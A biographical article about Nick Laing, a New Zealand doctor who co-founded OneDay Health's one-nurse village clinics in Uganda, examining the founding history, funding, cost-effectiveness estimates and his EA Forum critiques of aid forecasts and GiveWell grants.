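# Nick Laing: doctor in Uganda, co-founder of OneDay Health and EA Forum writer

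## From medical school in New Zealand to running clinics in Uganda

Nick Laing is a New Zealand doctor who has lived and worked in Gulu, a city in northern Uganda, since 2013. He co-founded and runs OneDay Health, a non-profit that opens clinics with a single nurse in villages far from any government health facility. By the end of 2025 it had 74 clinics and had treated 417,000 patients, according to *OneDay Health*, a profile by DRK Foundation, one of its American funders.

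He is also a prominent writer in effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. He posts as NickLaing on the EA Forum, the movement's main public discussion site. By late 2025 he had 10,736 karma, a running score of users' votes on his posts and comments. In one post, he argued that his clinics look more cost-effective than the top programmes of GiveWell, an evaluator of global health charities, though with "huge uncertainty". He also checks other charities' estimates against what he has seen in Uganda, and he wants the movement to keep room for global health and to distrust AI companies.

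Most public information about Laing's career comes from Laing himself, chiefly from an autobiographical Forum post of July 2025, and from interviews and articles for his university and his funders. Funders' biographies are a weak check on his account, since they probably repeat what he supplied. The newsletters of Gulu Connection, a small Christian charity in Birmingham, England, are a better check. The charity paid for medicines and staff at rural health centres that Laing supervised, and its volunteers wrote about the work as it happened.

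### Training and the move to Gulu

Laing received his medical degree from the University of Otago in 2009 and a diploma in child health there in 2012, according to the university, which interviewed him for its medical school's 150th anniversary. He describes himself as a below-average student who had decided by his second year that poorer countries needed doctors more than New Zealand did. His first year as a hospital doctor strengthened that view. He spent his days doing paperwork behind three other doctors, who discussed each patient for an hour, and he thought his leaving would make little difference to New Zealand. He has since added that those long discussions are part of why New Zealand's care is so good. Years before he had heard of effective altruism, Laing was using what effective altruists would call counterfactual reasoning, judging the value of a doctor's work by what would have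 happened to the patients without that doctor.

He worked at Christchurch Hospital, paid off a $100,000 student loan in three years and took a diploma in tropical medicine from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine. He did not specialise, because the training looked too long. He now advises younger doctors to follow a similar path and work for two to four years, take a course in tropical medicine, and go abroad before it is too late.

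The couple arrived in Gulu in 2013, according to *Nick and Tessa Laing*, a New Zealand Church Missionary Society page for supporters. The Anglican Church in New Zealand paid for Laing to go, and he worked as an ordinary medical officer in a Catholic hospital, a combination that still amuses him. He has called his motives at the time naive, with some "saviour complex". On the medical ward he had few tests or scans, and he learned from Ugandan colleagues how to manage without them. On average, two patients died there every day, often unexpectedly.

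He then moved from the ward into management. The Anglican Diocese of Northern Uganda ran ten rural health centres, and *Update* (2016), from the charity Gulu Connection, shows him working in the diocesan health office by June 2016. The charity's *Effective Transformation* reprints a supervision report that he signed as Health Co-ordinator in March 2017, which shows what the job involved. His team visited each centre every quarter, scored it against set criteria and ranked it against the other nine. The report covers Oberabic, a centre in a very poor area that saw 400 to 500 outpatients a month. Oberabic scored 40 out of 47 for organisation and 20 out of 29 for medical quality. Its medical quality score had risen from 4 out of 15 in August 2015 to 23 out of 29 in October 2016, then fallen to 14 two months later.

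Laing noted in the report that the HIV test kits had expired, folic acid had run out, the patients' latrine was dirty and nobody was filling in the stock book. He was pleased that staff had stopped giving antibiotics for colds and similar infections, but they followed the treatment guidelines only 70% of the time, against a target of 75%. He called prescribing quality the most important measure of their performance. The scores measure how staff worked and do not show how many patients recovered. They do support what he told his university, that he learned in these years how well talented and motivated nurses could diagnose and treat patients, because by 2017 he had spent at least a year measuring it.

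The same job took him and a colleague, the nurse Emmanuel Ochola, past villages that had no health care. One was Apaa, about 15 miles from Oberabic. In *Oberabic Visit on September 5th As Good as it Gets*, Pete (2017) recalled a resident of Apaa telling him matter-of-factly, "when our people get ill, they die." OneDay Health later called areas like this "healthcare black holes", meaning populated places more than 5 km from a government health facility.

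### Aid agencies, a book and a year in Cambridge

Laing also grew disillusioned with the large aid agencies during this period. Northern Uganda had come out of a long civil war, and international charities were running projects all around him. His neighbours went to agricultural trainings and "resilience" workshops and praised them on camera, then complained to him privately that nothing had changed and asked why nobody just gave them the money. World Vision, a large Christian charity, annoyed him most because he could find no evidence for the "holistic approach" it advertised. These are one person's observations from one district, and they don't show how the programmes performed elsewhere.

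When Laing was about 30, a friend recommended *Doing Good Better*, a book by the philosopher William MacAskill that introduced many readers to effective altruism. Laing recognised the inefficient and unscientific charity world that MacAskill described and resolved not to add to it. He says he then forgot about effective altruism for a year.

Laing went to Cambridge in 2018 because his wife was starting a doctorate there, and stayed for about ten months. Gulu Connection's January 2019 newsletter describes him as away studying, and its *It has been a long time* (2019) reports that the couple were back in Uganda in July of that year. In Cambridge he met the student EA group, most of them ten years younger than he was. Among them were Clare Donaldson, who went on to direct the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, a charity that works against lead poisoning, and Neel Nanda, now an AI researcher.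 On his Forum profile, Laing still thanks the group for helping him see that he could do more good by concentrating on remote places. He writes that he learned from the group that he had real choices to make even within public health in northern Uganda.

His master's degree in public health required a dissertation, and he used it to put those choices side by side in a cost-effectiveness analysis. Such an analysis divides what a programme costs by the health it produces, so that unlike programmes become comparable. The usual unit of health is the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY: one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. The DALYs from a disease are the sum of two parts:

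DALYs = years of life lost to early death + (years lived with the illness × a severity weight between 0 and 1)

Someone who dies 40 years early loses 40 DALYs, while someone who spends half a year with an illness of weight 0.2 loses 0.1. A programme that costs $50,000 and prevents 500 DALYs therefore costs $100 per DALY. Because an early death counts for much more than a passing illness, programmes that prevent deaths among small children score well. A clinic should get full credit only for patients who would otherwise have gone without treatment, and that number is difficult to estimate. Laing later posted an estimate for his own clinics on the Forum, and readers of *Remote health centers in Uganda* pressed him on this point.

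The dissertation compared different ways of delivering health care. Laing says it found that tiny health centres could probably do more good than larger facilities, and more than his own work as a doctor. Mulago Foundation's *Nick Laing*, another funder's profile, confirms that the thesis dealt with the costs of different health models in Uganda but gives no findings, so the conclusion rests on his word. He was also not neutral, since he and Ochola had begun opening one-nurse clinics shortly before he left for Cambridge because, as he puts it, they saw a need and it seemed like a good idea. Ochola was supervising eight new units while he was away. Laing therefore had the idea for small clinics before the analysis, which gave him a reason to make them his main work in place of treating patients and managing larger centres.

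He thinks of a career in "seasons" of three to five years, and he and his wife decide every three years whether to stay in Uganda. OneDay Health became his next season. In 2025 he still practised medicine a couple of mornings a week at a local clinic, and NZCMS's *Lukwiya Health Fellowship* names him as the person who oversees visiting New Zealand health workers at St Philip's, a church health centre in Gulu.

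### Who founded OneDay Health, and when

Published accounts disagree on when OneDay Health was founded and by whom. The DRK Foundation gives 2015 as the founding year and profiles Laing and Ochola as its leaders. The Queen's Commonwealth Trust, a British charity that funds young leaders, gives 2016 and names two founders, Laing and Pranav Sridhar, a social entrepreneur from India. In his university interview, published in 2025, Laing said that he and Ochola had started it seven years earlier, which suggests 2017 or 2018.

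The two earlier dates are hard to reconcile with how the founders met. OneDay Health's *Governance Board* says that Laing and Sridhar met in Denmark at UNLEASH, an international programme in which teams develop projects for social problems. Laing attended it in 2017, so the pair cannot have founded anything together in 2016. In a Forum post of August 2023, Ochola placed his final year of nursing school seven years earlier, which suggests he was still a student in about 2016. OneDay Health's *Management Team* adds that he began his career in South Sudan before he met Laing. A partnership between the two in 2015 is therefore very unlikely.

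The newsletters are again the closest thing to a primary record. They describe a "tiny health centre started from scratch in the jungle" at Punu Dyang, in the Apaa area, as a satellite of Oberabic. The October 2019 issue dates it to 2017, but the January 2019 issue says it opened "last year", meaning 2018. Laing's March 2017 supervision report lists four outreach trips a month from Oberabic and no satellite clinic. The Queen's Commonwealth Trust counts Punu Dyang among the first OneDay Health centres and puts the total at four in early 2018. The first clinic therefore most likely opened between spring 2017 and early 2018. These sources date the opening of a clinic staffed by a nurse rather than a legal registration. DRK may be referring to an earlier step, but its page does not explain the date.

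The plan to open more than one clinic came from UNLEASH. In *UNLEASH solution set to open 25 health care centers in rural Uganda*, Laing recalls staying up all night to finish his application before the deadline. His team had so many ideas that they took a vote, choosing hubs of remote health centres over a door-to-door diabetes service by four votes to two. They lost in the first round of the competition but promised each other to open at least one centre anyway. The other members gradually dropped out, except Sridhar, who stayed involved from India. Laing writes that he had imagined only one health centre, but Sridhar pushed for ten. Just over a year later they had ten, which is reasonably consistent with the eight that Gulu Connection counted in January 2019.

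In that 2020 article, Laing calls Sridhar a co-founder and Ochola "our hub manager". By 2023 Ochola was signing himself co-founder and regional manager, and OneDay Health's website now credits all three men. Dickson (2024), in the parish newsletter item *An update from Drs Nick & Tessa Laing in Uganda*, names Laing and his wife as the founders, though Laing's message that follows calls Ochola a co-founder. Weiss Goitiandia, who interviewed Laing for a public health podcast, credits only Laing. The evidence best supports crediting all three men, because Laing and Ochola opened and ran the first clinics, and Sridhar worked with Laing on the strategy for multiplying them.

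All of these accounts leave out the diocese. In 2019 a father whose son had recovered from pneumonia at Punu Dyang thanked the diocese for bringing the health centre there, and the mission society described Laing's new clinics as an extension of his work with Anglican health centres. Gulu Connection was helping pay for drugs and staff at Punu Dyang and Oberabic. OneDay Health seems to have grown out of a church health office and gradually separated from it, which may be one reason sources give different founding dates.

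### The funders

The first $10,000 came from crowdfunding and churches. About three years in, an old friend from medical school offered on Facebook to help Laing and then gave more than $50,000, which paid for much of the first big expansion. Institutional money followed from UNLEASH. The team pitched on the main stage at a second event in 2019, which was Ochola's first trip outside Uganda, and won $5,000 from the Hempel Foundation for two new centres. Contacts there nominated OneDay Health to the Queen's Commonwealth Trust, which became its largest institutional backer. The Trust paid for ten centres that opened in March 2021 and for the first training course for the full staff, with 25 nurses from 16 districts.

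In October 2023 the London School of Economics chose OneDay Health for its 100x Impact Accelerator, a programme for social enterprises that might reach millions of people, which came with the largest single grant OneDay Health had received. Mulago and DRK began supporting it in 2025. Mulago's stated reasons include Laing himself, whom it describes as "obsessively thrifty" and as someone who gets around by bicycle and enjoys cost-effectiveness research. As funding grew, the number of clinics rose from 14 in 2020 to 36 in August 2023, when RNZ's *Calling Home* (2023) interviewed Laing for New Zealand radio, and to 53 by early 2025. OneDay Health opened 24 centres in 2025 and plans to have more than 120 by 2027.

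## How OneDay Health's one-nurse clinics work and what they achieve

Laing's main professional claim is that one trained nurse in a rented room, with no other clinic nearby, does more good per dollar than a larger health facility. Malaria and childhood pneumonia cause most of the harm that his clinics can prevent, and a nurse with test kits, cheap medicines and clear guidelines can treat both. Either illness can turn dangerous within a day or two, so a basic clinic within walking distance may help a sick child more than a better-equipped one that the family reaches late or not at all. A one-nurse clinic also cost only about $350 a month to run in 2023, and patients paid three quarters of that. Because these patients had worse options than almost anyone else in Uganda, treating them should make more difference than treating people in town.

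The Ugandan government runs clinics much like OneDay Health's, called Health Centre IIs, where a nurse sees outpatients from a population of about 5,000. But Laing wrote in 2023 that the government had opened at most one new health centre in northern Uganda in ten years, because it preferred to upgrade existing ones. He directly compared small clinics with larger facilities only in his master's dissertation. *Remote health centers in Uganda*, his 2023 Forum post, estimates the value of the small clinics alone and compares it with GiveWell's top programmes, so that estimate can't show whether upgrading was the wrong choice.

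OneDay Health estimates in *The Challenge* that 100 million sub-Saharan Africans live in healthcare black holes. It argues that private clinics can't make a profit among people so poor, and that charities prefer places that are easier to reach. It also argues that small clinics have become practical only in the last ten years. Remote villages now have iron-roofed buildings to rent, solar power is affordable, a nurse can phone for advice or order drugs from almost anywhere, and a pickup truck can get through on most dirt roads for most of the year. Uganda also has thousands of newly qualified nurses who can't find jobs, so the clinics probably take few staff from other facilities.

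### Choosing a place

OneDay Health starts by mapping access to health care. *Health AIM*, Ochola's Forum post of August 2023, describes the tool the team built for this, mostly in volunteers' time. Health AIM (Accessibility Identification Map) combines four kinds of public data: the location and level of health facilities, the road network at three grades of quality, population estimates for squares of 100 by 100 metres, and barriers such as hills and water. It colours the country in shades of red, darkest where care is hardest to reach. Users can click on any point to see the travel time to the nearest facility, or draw a shape around an area to estimate how many people live there, and how many are small children or women of childbearing age.

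Ochola wanted other organisations to use the map too. He wrote that charities based in Gulu mostly work within an hour's drive of town. When OneDay Health opened a clinic at Te Olam in 2019, a US-funded project was giving pregnant women vouchers for antenatal care and delivery. The project handed out the vouchers through large health centres, and Te Olam had none nearby, so the women there didn't get them.

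OneDay Health and its recent funders, Mulago Foundation and DRK Foundation, now describe the mapping as AI-powered. The mapping Ochola describes doesn't require AI, since travel times can be calculated from roads, terrain and clinic locations. The team may have added AI since 2023, but neither OneDay Health nor the funders explain what the AI does.

Staff then visit the darkest areas. According to OneDay Health's *Our Five Step Launch Process*, they check that enough people live there, ask whether the community wants a clinic, and look for a two-room building to rent. They pick eight to ten sites in the same area, which form a hub under one manager. A typical clinic serves 2,000 to 8,000 people, and isolation can justify one near the lower end of that range. In early 2024, for example, the team was planning a clinic for 3,000 people on an island in a swampy lake in eastern Uganda because,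 as Laing wrote in Dickson's newsletter item, the islanders found it so hard to get care.

The clinics rely on fees, so OneDay Health serves the neediest places that can pay for most of a nurse's costs. This can exclude places with greater need. Replying to Annette Nakakande, a Ugandan commenter on his 2023 post, Laing said the situation was worst in the far north-east, around Karamoja, but that people there were too few and too poor for the model to work. He thought a more heavily subsidised version might work there one day.

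### Opening, treating and supervising

Workers cement the floor and add partitions and doors. One pickup truck then brings the nurse and everything the clinic needs: furniture, a small solar unit, a smartphone for monthly reports, receipt books, intravenous drugs and fluids, and about 50 kinds of tablet. The nurse sees the first patients that day, while village health workers tell 300 nearby households about the clinic. The whole process takes about a month from the first visit.

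The nurse follows written guidelines for 30 conditions, from malaria and diarrhoea to high blood pressure and diabetes, and also provides contraception and pregnancy care. For severely ill patients, the nurse can inject antibiotics and refer them to a larger facility. OneDay Health's *Scalable Architecture* says the 30 conditions make up more than 95% of the local disease burden, while DRK says the clinics can treat 80% to 95% of it. Neither gives a source. A clinic that treats a condition may not be able to treat its worst cases, so the share of harm it can prevent is probably lower.

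A manager visits every week for the first month, and every month after that, to check diagnoses, treatment, organisation and accounts. Some managers were once clinic nurses. Elec Alfred was the nurse at the early clinic at Punu Dyang, the only health centre within 20 km. Queen's Commonwealth Trust credits him with saving patients there from seizures and malaria and with performing emergency deliveries. He later became manager of a new hub at Soroti. OneDay Health reports on its fundraising page, *Equip Ugandan Clinics To Save Lives*, that his first two clinics there saw over 700 patients between them in two months.

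### Fees and closures

A visit costs the patient less than $2, including a malaria test and a full course of treatment. OneDay Health aims for each clinic to see 200 patients a month, to cover half its running costs from fees within six months, and to cover 75% to 100% within a year. Managers then decide with the community whether to keep the clinic, move it or close it. OneDay Health expects at least three quarters of its clinics to remain viable indefinitely.

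Patients' fees covered an average of 75% of the clinics' running costs in 2023, although DRK says that fees cover a clinic's operating expenses in full. Laing wrote that the share had been closer to 100% three years earlier, before COVID, inflation and a weak economy reduced the number of patients. Some clinics break even. Anepkide, the most remote clinic in its hub, was seeing 250 patients a month after six months and earning more than it spent.

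In 2023, the average clinic saw 150 patients a month, who paid $1.75 each, or $262.50 in total. At that rate it would need 200 patients a month, OneDay Health's target, to raise the full $350, although more patients would also use more medicine. Mulago says OneDay Health aimed to treat 100,000 patients in 2025. If it did so with the 50 to 74 clinics it had open that year, the average clinic saw between 110 and 170 a month. DRK's statement therefore probably describes the goal, or the better clinics, rather than the average.

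By the time of the 2023 post, OneDay Health had closed 8 of the 46 clinics it had opened, or 17% (Laing gives 15%). That is better than the one in four that OneDay Health allows for, but many of the surviving clinics were still young, and some may have closed since. Closures do little financial harm because a clinic costs so little to open. If a quarter of clinics closed after one year and the rest lasted five, the start-up cost would rise only from $50 to $62.50 per month of operation.

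Patients' fees may also make the model harder for the government to copy. Laing hopes the government might one day take over the clinics or open its own version. A commenter on his post pointed out that Uganda had abolished fees in public clinics in the early 2000s and would struggle politically to bring them back in remote areas alone. Without fees, the government would have to spend several times as much as OneDay Health's donors do.

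### Growth, AI and the US aid cuts

By mid-2023, OneDay Health had 38 clinics and had treated over 150,000 patients. It reached its 200,000th patient later that year. By the end of 2025 it had 74 clinics and had treated 417,000 patients, the latest reliable totals. Laing's EA Forum profile (NickLaing) still gave an outdated count of 53 clinics in October 2026. The patient totals probably count visits rather than different people, since 74 clinics serving a few thousand people each would otherwise have treated nearly everyone in their areas.

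DRK reports that OneDay Health plans to introduce digital patient records and an AI tool to help nurses with diagnosis, but gives no date or test results. In *NickLaing's Quick takes*, a thread of short Forum posts, Laing writes that AI already helps OneDay Health provide care. He was "gutted" that Claude Corps would run only in the United States. The programme, from the AI company Anthropic, places paid interns with non-profits to help them use AI. The interns receive $85,000 for the year, and Laing wrote that Anthropic could pay them $200,000 if it liked, as long as they helped OneDay Health use AI well.

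In the same thread, Laing called the sudden US aid cuts of 2025 "very harmful" and said they directly affected his nurses and patients, but he did not say how. OneDay Health's known backers are private, so the damage may have come through the health services around its clinics. In De Sam Lazaro's PBS report of April 2026, *Uganda sees spike in disease related deaths after elimination of USAID*, Peter Waiswa, a health researcher at Makerere University in Kampala, said that American money had paid many of the workers in HIV clinics and that the systems for following up patients had not recovered. OneDay Health expanded in 2025 despite the cuts.

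### The 2023 estimate

Laing first built his cost-effectiveness model for his dissertation and updated it in 2023 with a year of patient numbers from 38 clinics. For each illness, he calculated:

DALYs averted per treatment = average DALYs lost per case in Uganda × chance that the diagnosis is right × chance that the treatment works

He then multiplied the result by the number of patients that an average clinic treated each month.

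| Treatment | Patients a month | DALYs averted per patient | DALYs averted a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria, under five | 28.2 | 0.179 | 5.05 |
| Malaria, over five | 40.1 | 0.131 | 5.25 |
| Pneumonia, under five | 7 | 0.375 | 2.63 |
| Pneumonia, over five | 2 | 0.036 | 0.07 |
| Diarrhoea, under five | 7 | 0.021 | 0.15 |
| Sexually transmitted infections | 7.3 | 0.00038 | 0.00 |
| Contraceptive injections | 3.8 | 0.146 | 0.55 |
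| **Total** | | | **13.70** |

Malaria accounts for 10.30 of the 13.70 DALYs, so the estimate depends heavily on the malaria figure. Laing took the figure for contraception from Lafiya Nigeria, a family planning charity, and reduced it by 30%, an amount he admits is arbitrary. He thinks the value for sexually transmitted infections, about three hours of healthy life per patient, is far too low because it ignores miscarriages and stillbirths. He also left out the 40% of patients who came with other conditions.

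Donors paid $3,000 to open each clinic, which Laing spread over five years at $50 a month. They also paid the quarter of running costs that fees did not cover, $87.50 a month. Dividing the total of $137.50 a month by the 13.70 DALYs averted each month gives about $10 per DALY. The $3,000 plus a year of the running subsidy comes to about $4,000, the price OneDay Health now quotes for a new clinic.

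Laing excluded patients' fees from that figure because he considered them offset by savings on travel. A visit cost the average patient $1.50, while the return trip to the nearest government facility cost $3. His more cautious estimate includes the fees. It starts with the full cost of a clinic, $400 a month, and subtracts $105 for the fees of patients whose conditions he had left out. The remaining $295 gives $21.50 per DALY.

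Laing converted the cost per DALY into a cost per life saved by multiplying it by 82, the years lost when a newborn dies instead of living to 82. This gives about $820 per life for donors' money alone and $1,766 with fees. The post's summary gives the lower figure as $850, however, and its yearly total of 166.4 DALYs should be 164.4. The post also converts that total into 2.25 lives a year, but dividing by 82 gives about two. These discrepancies are tiny compared with the uncertainty in the inputs.

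By 2023 the organisation had spent about $220,000 in total and treated 150,000 patients, which allows a rough check on the model's costs. If each patient gained as much as the average patient in the model, the clinics averted about 13,700 DALYs, at $16 per DALY. This is higher than the model's $10 mainly because it includes the whole cost of opening 46 clinics, most of which still had years to run. The model's costs therefore look realistic, and most of the doubt concerns the benefits.

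### How many patients would have found treatment anyway?

Laing calls his handling of the counterfactual the biggest weakness in the calculation. He writes that many of his patients would have got treatment elsewhere, at greater expense, but the formula has no term for this. Instead, he uses the national average burden per case, which includes people who got good treatment, late treatment or none. Since most Ugandans with malaria get treated, that average understates the harm of untreated malaria. But he also counts that whole average burden as averted by the clinic, even for a patient who would have found the same drugs a few hours later.

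One of these errors understates the benefit and the other overstates it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an untreated case causes 0.5 DALYs and a treated one 0.1, and that 80% of cases nationally get treatment. The average case then causes 0.18 DALYs. If none of a clinic's patients would have found care elsewhere, the true benefit is 0.4 DALYs per patient, and the method's figure of 0.18 is less than half of that. If 80% would have found equally good care, the true benefit is 0.08, and the method's figure is more than double that. Which error is larger depends on how many patients would have found care elsewhere, which nobody has measured.

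One commenter proposed adding the missing term by multiplying the burden of untreated malaria by the chance that the patient would otherwise have gone without treatment. Laing agreed that this was cleaner but knew of no clear figure for untreated malaria. He also objected that the choice isn't simply between treatment and no treatment, because malaria parasites multiply exponentially, so a few hours' delay can matter, and other providers often misdiagnose. The commenter then suggested valuing each treatment by how soon the patient got it and subtracting the value of the later treatment they might have had instead, but thought this too elaborate for such a small charity.

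Another commenter, Ray Kennedy, suggested surveying how often families sought care before and after a clinic opened. If visits rose from two a year to four, about half would be new, and the clinic would get full credit for those and partial credit for providing quicker or better care at the rest. Laing saw some value in this but expected the results to be hard to interpret. A bad malaria season raises visits whatever the clinic does, a good clinic may reduce them by making people healthier, and it isn't clear whether buying a few pills at a drug shop counts as care. Kennedy replied that OneDay Health could exclude malaria, or collect a full year of data first and compare the same months. Those changes would deal with seasonal variation reasonably well, but excluding malaria would leave out three quarters of the claimed benefit.

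A third proposal was to estimate the clinic's minimum benefit by assuming that every patient would otherwise have got equally good and timely care at a distant facility. The clinic would then have no health benefit, but patients would still save on travel. After subtracting the $1.50 visit fee from $3 in transport costs, 150 patients would save a total of $225 a month, at a monthly cost to donors of $137.50. The commenter who suggested this also sketched a mixed case that keeps 25% of Laing's DALYs and 75% of the financial savings, and roughly estimated that the health benefits would still be worth more than twenty times the savings. Laing said he had considered counting such savings and that OneDay Health should do so soon.

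In the mixed case, with only a quarter of the DALYs, donors would pay about $40 per DALY, or $3,300 per life by Laing's method. An *Economist* article that Laing quoted in August 2026 puts the cost of saving a child's life through charity at about $5,000. The clinics would still cost less than that, unless patients' fees count as a cost and their travel savings are left out, which raises the figure to about $7,100. Any direct comparison between GiveWell's figures and Laing's original $820 is too generous to his clinics, because GiveWell also adjusts for what would have happened anyway.

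Laing had better answers to suggestions that another kind of programme would do the same job. Paying for patients' transport would require someone to judge over the phone who was really ill, in places where many people have no phone signal. Community health workers, who have basic training and treat people in their own villages, usually treat only children under five, and for only three illnesses. He put their cost at $4 to $10 per patient, against $1 to $2 for his clinics, but he estimated the health workers' cost from other organisations' budgets. His own 2023 figures for the clinics come to $2.67 per visit with fees and start-up costs included. He acknowledged that many randomised trials support community health workers and that none has tested his clinics.

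Laing tried to measure the uncertainty with a simulation that varied the inputs 1,000 times, and the results ranged from half to double his estimate. He had run it on an earlier version of the model, could not remember exactly how, and thought it greatly understated the real uncertainty. The simulation varied only the numbers already in the model, so it could not test for the missing counterfactual.

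No outside evaluation of the clinics' effect on health has appeared since. OneDay Health surveyed patients by phone in 2023, and 95% said they would recommend their clinic. This supports the idea that people value the service, but the survey left out anyone without a phone and didn't measure whether fewer people died. Another commenter suggested using the Malaria Atlas Project's local estimates of the disease to compare deaths near clinics with deaths in remote areas. Laing agreed that this would make the analysis more accurate. It would still be a model, and only a trial could measure the effect directly.

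In 2023 Laing estimated that a trial or long-term study would cost five to ten times OneDay Health's annual budget. He suggested randomly choosing which remote communities received a clinic, as researchers had done in Uganda with community health workers from the charity Living Goods. OneDay Health plans to open more than 45 new clinics by 2027. If it randomly chose which villages got clinics first, it could compare deaths and illness there with those in villages still waiting, and most of the extra cost would be for data collection.

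## His criticism of aid and charity estimates

Laing thinks that anyone estimating the effects of aid in a poor country should check the result against what people working there see, and should not present an uncertain effect as certain. He has argued this mostly on the EA Forum, by examining other organisations' numbers. His years in Ugandan clinics have helped him spot doubtful assumptions. His counter-estimates are rougher than theirs, and he has withdrawn parts of several after readers replied.

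Laing has 10,736 karma. Another user who looked through the rankings put the Forum's top-ranked user at about 27,600. A December 2025 snapshot of his profile, NickLaing, lists 20 posts from July 2023 to July 2025, one of them by Ochola. It leaves out Laing's 2023 estimate for his own clinics, so the full number of posts is higher. Karma counts votes rather than comments, so his total can't show whether he is one of the Forum's most prolific commenters.

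### The UNAIDS forecast

After the US aid cuts of 2025, the BBC quoted Winnie Byanyima, head of the United Nations AIDS programme (UNAIDS), as saying that AIDS deaths would rise by 6.3 million over five years if the funding did not return. About 630,000 people had died of AIDS-related illness in 2023, so yearly deaths would have had to triple. Laing, posting as NickLaing, called the number impossible, though he did not defend the cuts.

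He started from about 21 million Africans on HIV treatment and subtracted roughly 5 million in South Africa whose treatment did not depend on American money. For the forecast to come true, about 39% of the remaining 16 million would have to die. He then looked up how long people with HIV had lived in Africa before modern drugs arrived, and found that about 80% were still alive five years after infection. If every one of the 16 million lost treatment and nobody replaced it, the result would be:

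16 million × (1 − 0.80) = 3.2 million deaths in five years

He thought the real figure would be far lower. Some of these people would have died even on treatment. Uganda and many other countries had about a year's supply of drugs, which would leave four untreated years and, by his figures, halve the deaths again. He also expected most governments to prioritize HIV drugs over other health spending, and guessed that about half of patients would buy their own if they had to.

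The user Jason replied that a single sentence in a news story was weak evidence against Byanyima. He suggested that she might have said 6.3 million more people would die if nobody funded the work, and that the reporter might have dropped the condition. He added that many readers would assume other funders would step in, so they might adjust for this twice if the figure already accounted for it. Laing called these "really good points" and wondered whether he should have raised the matter. But he had searched for a fuller statement and found only that Byanyima had reposted the same sentence, and he still thought the number was too high by at least a factor of two.

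His 3.2 million is a less reliable upper limit than he suggests. The 80% survival rate counts from infection, but people on treatment have usually carried the virus for years, and many started the drugs only after their immune systems had weakened, so they could die sooner after stopping. His calculation also omits new infections, including those of babies, who die much faster without treatment. Laing showed that the forecast needed an explanation, but he didn't prove it impossible. His view of what governments and families would do draws on life in Uganda, and he offered no data for it.

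### Paying for three children's care

Laing's highest-scoring post in the snapshot, with 413 points, describes an attempt to apply charity calculations to individual patients. In early 2024 he reported that he and his wife had spent two months looking for people with deadly but treatable illnesses who couldn't pay for care. He asked OneDay Health managers to watch for cases and did the same at the clinic where he worked. The couple helped three girls and turned down about five other cases. He used $5,500 per life saved, his figure for GiveWell's top charities, as a benchmark.

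For each girl he estimated:

cost per life saved = cost ÷ (chance she would not get treatment otherwise × gain in her chance of survival × quality of life afterwards)

This formula contains the counterfactual term that his estimate for the clinics lacks.

| Illness | Cost | Chance of no other help | Survival without and with care | Quality of life | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infected burns | $600 | 90% | 10%, 25% | 70% | $6,349 |
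| Severe malnutrition | $300 | 50% | 60%, 80% | 75% | $4,000 |
| Blocked heart valve | $3,100 | 90% | 10%, 60% | 100% | $6,889 |

The costs include what hospitals and their donors contributed. The girl with burns improved at first, but surgeons postponed her skin graft because of a fever and she died two days later. The malnourished baby recovered. The third girl was still waiting for surgery when Laing wrote, because Uganda's only heart bypass machine for children had been out of order for three months.

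Together, the three cases cost $4,000 and were expected to save 0.62 lives, or about $6,500 per life. That is close to the benchmark, but it leaves out the time spent finding patients. Laing had hoped the idea might grow into a charity, but he became less enthusiastic because suitable cases were hard to find and a larger programme would have to pay people to look for them. He also admitted that he would probably have helped the girl with the heart defect whatever the estimate.

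One reader built a separate spreadsheet and got similar results, but the results varied widely depending on the assumed chance of survival without help, which Laing had guessed from clinical experience. Another reader thought the benchmark was too strict, because photographs of real children might attract donors who would never give to GiveWell. When someone suggested that Laing simply trust his medical judgement, he disagreed, saying that his intuitions about what will do the most good often don't hold up when he works out the numbers.

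### Two disputes with GiveWell

In June 2025 Laing questioned a grant of about $6 million for "technical support units", teams of three to five local experts who would work inside African health ministries for 12 to 18 months. GiveWell had recommended the grant with Open Philanthropy, a large funder of EA causes now called Coefficient Giving. The money went to two big non-profits, the Clinton Health Access Initiative (CHAI) and PATH. The teams were to help six countries cope with the American cuts, and GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 4* names Uganda as one of the six.

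Laing wrote in *Technical Support Units* that he admired GiveWell because its grants almost certainly saved lives, but that he couldn't say the same of grants for advisers in ministries. Donors had paid for such advisers since the 1950s, yet the reviews he found had very little evidence that the advisers improved health. GiveWell had argued that the grant would pay for itself if a few million dollars of government spending became 20% to 30% more cost-effective. Laing answered that a small change to a large budget always looks valuable on paper but is hard to bring about. GiveWell hoped that better data would help, but Laing doubted that officials in Uganda cared much about data, and he thought politics decided most budgets. A commenter from South Africa whose organisation advises governments on economic growth agreed that better information alone rarely leads to better decisions.

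His other objections were less successful. He calculated that 24 staff on generous local salaries should cost no more than $2.5 million. GiveWell replied that the teams also covered seven Nigerian states, and that the budget included travel, benefits and support from global staff. He suggested a randomised trial with three of the six countries, then dropped the idea when a reader pointed out that six countries are far too few. He also objected that GiveWell had published no cost-effectiveness estimate, and he saw no reason to hurry. GiveWell said the estimate was coming and that ministries were already planning around the cuts. Other readers noted that the money came from GiveWell's All Grants Fund, whose donors accept more risk than donors to its top charities. Laing admitted he had overlooked how openly GiveWell said so.

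GiveWell agreed that the evidence was thin and planned to learn from the grantees' own reports and from conversations with other people involved. Laing thought this would teach GiveWell very little. He guessed that between a quarter and three quarters of such projects achieve nothing useful, and predicted that CHAI's last 20 reports would all describe success. He proposed that GiveWell's own staff assess the projects, choose the measures of success in advance without showing them to the grantees, and tell the grantees that GiveWell expected many of the teams to fail. This proposal is his best contribution to the dispute because it would help GiveWell discover if it was wrong.

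The estimate GiveWell later published assumed a 70% chance that the teams would make $20 million to $40 million of health spending in each country about 20% more cost-effective. It also assumed that they would attract $40 million in new funding. Laing thought both were very unlikely, though he said his knowledge of Uganda's health ministry was limited. But he thought GiveWell was too pessimistic in putting the chance that someone else would have funded the work at 50%. He put it at 20% to 30%, which makes the grant look better. According to GiveWell's *Clinton Health Access Initiative (CHAI) Technical Support Units (TSUs) (April 2025)* (2025), CHAI received $4,657,500 of the money and now has until the end of 2026 to spend it.

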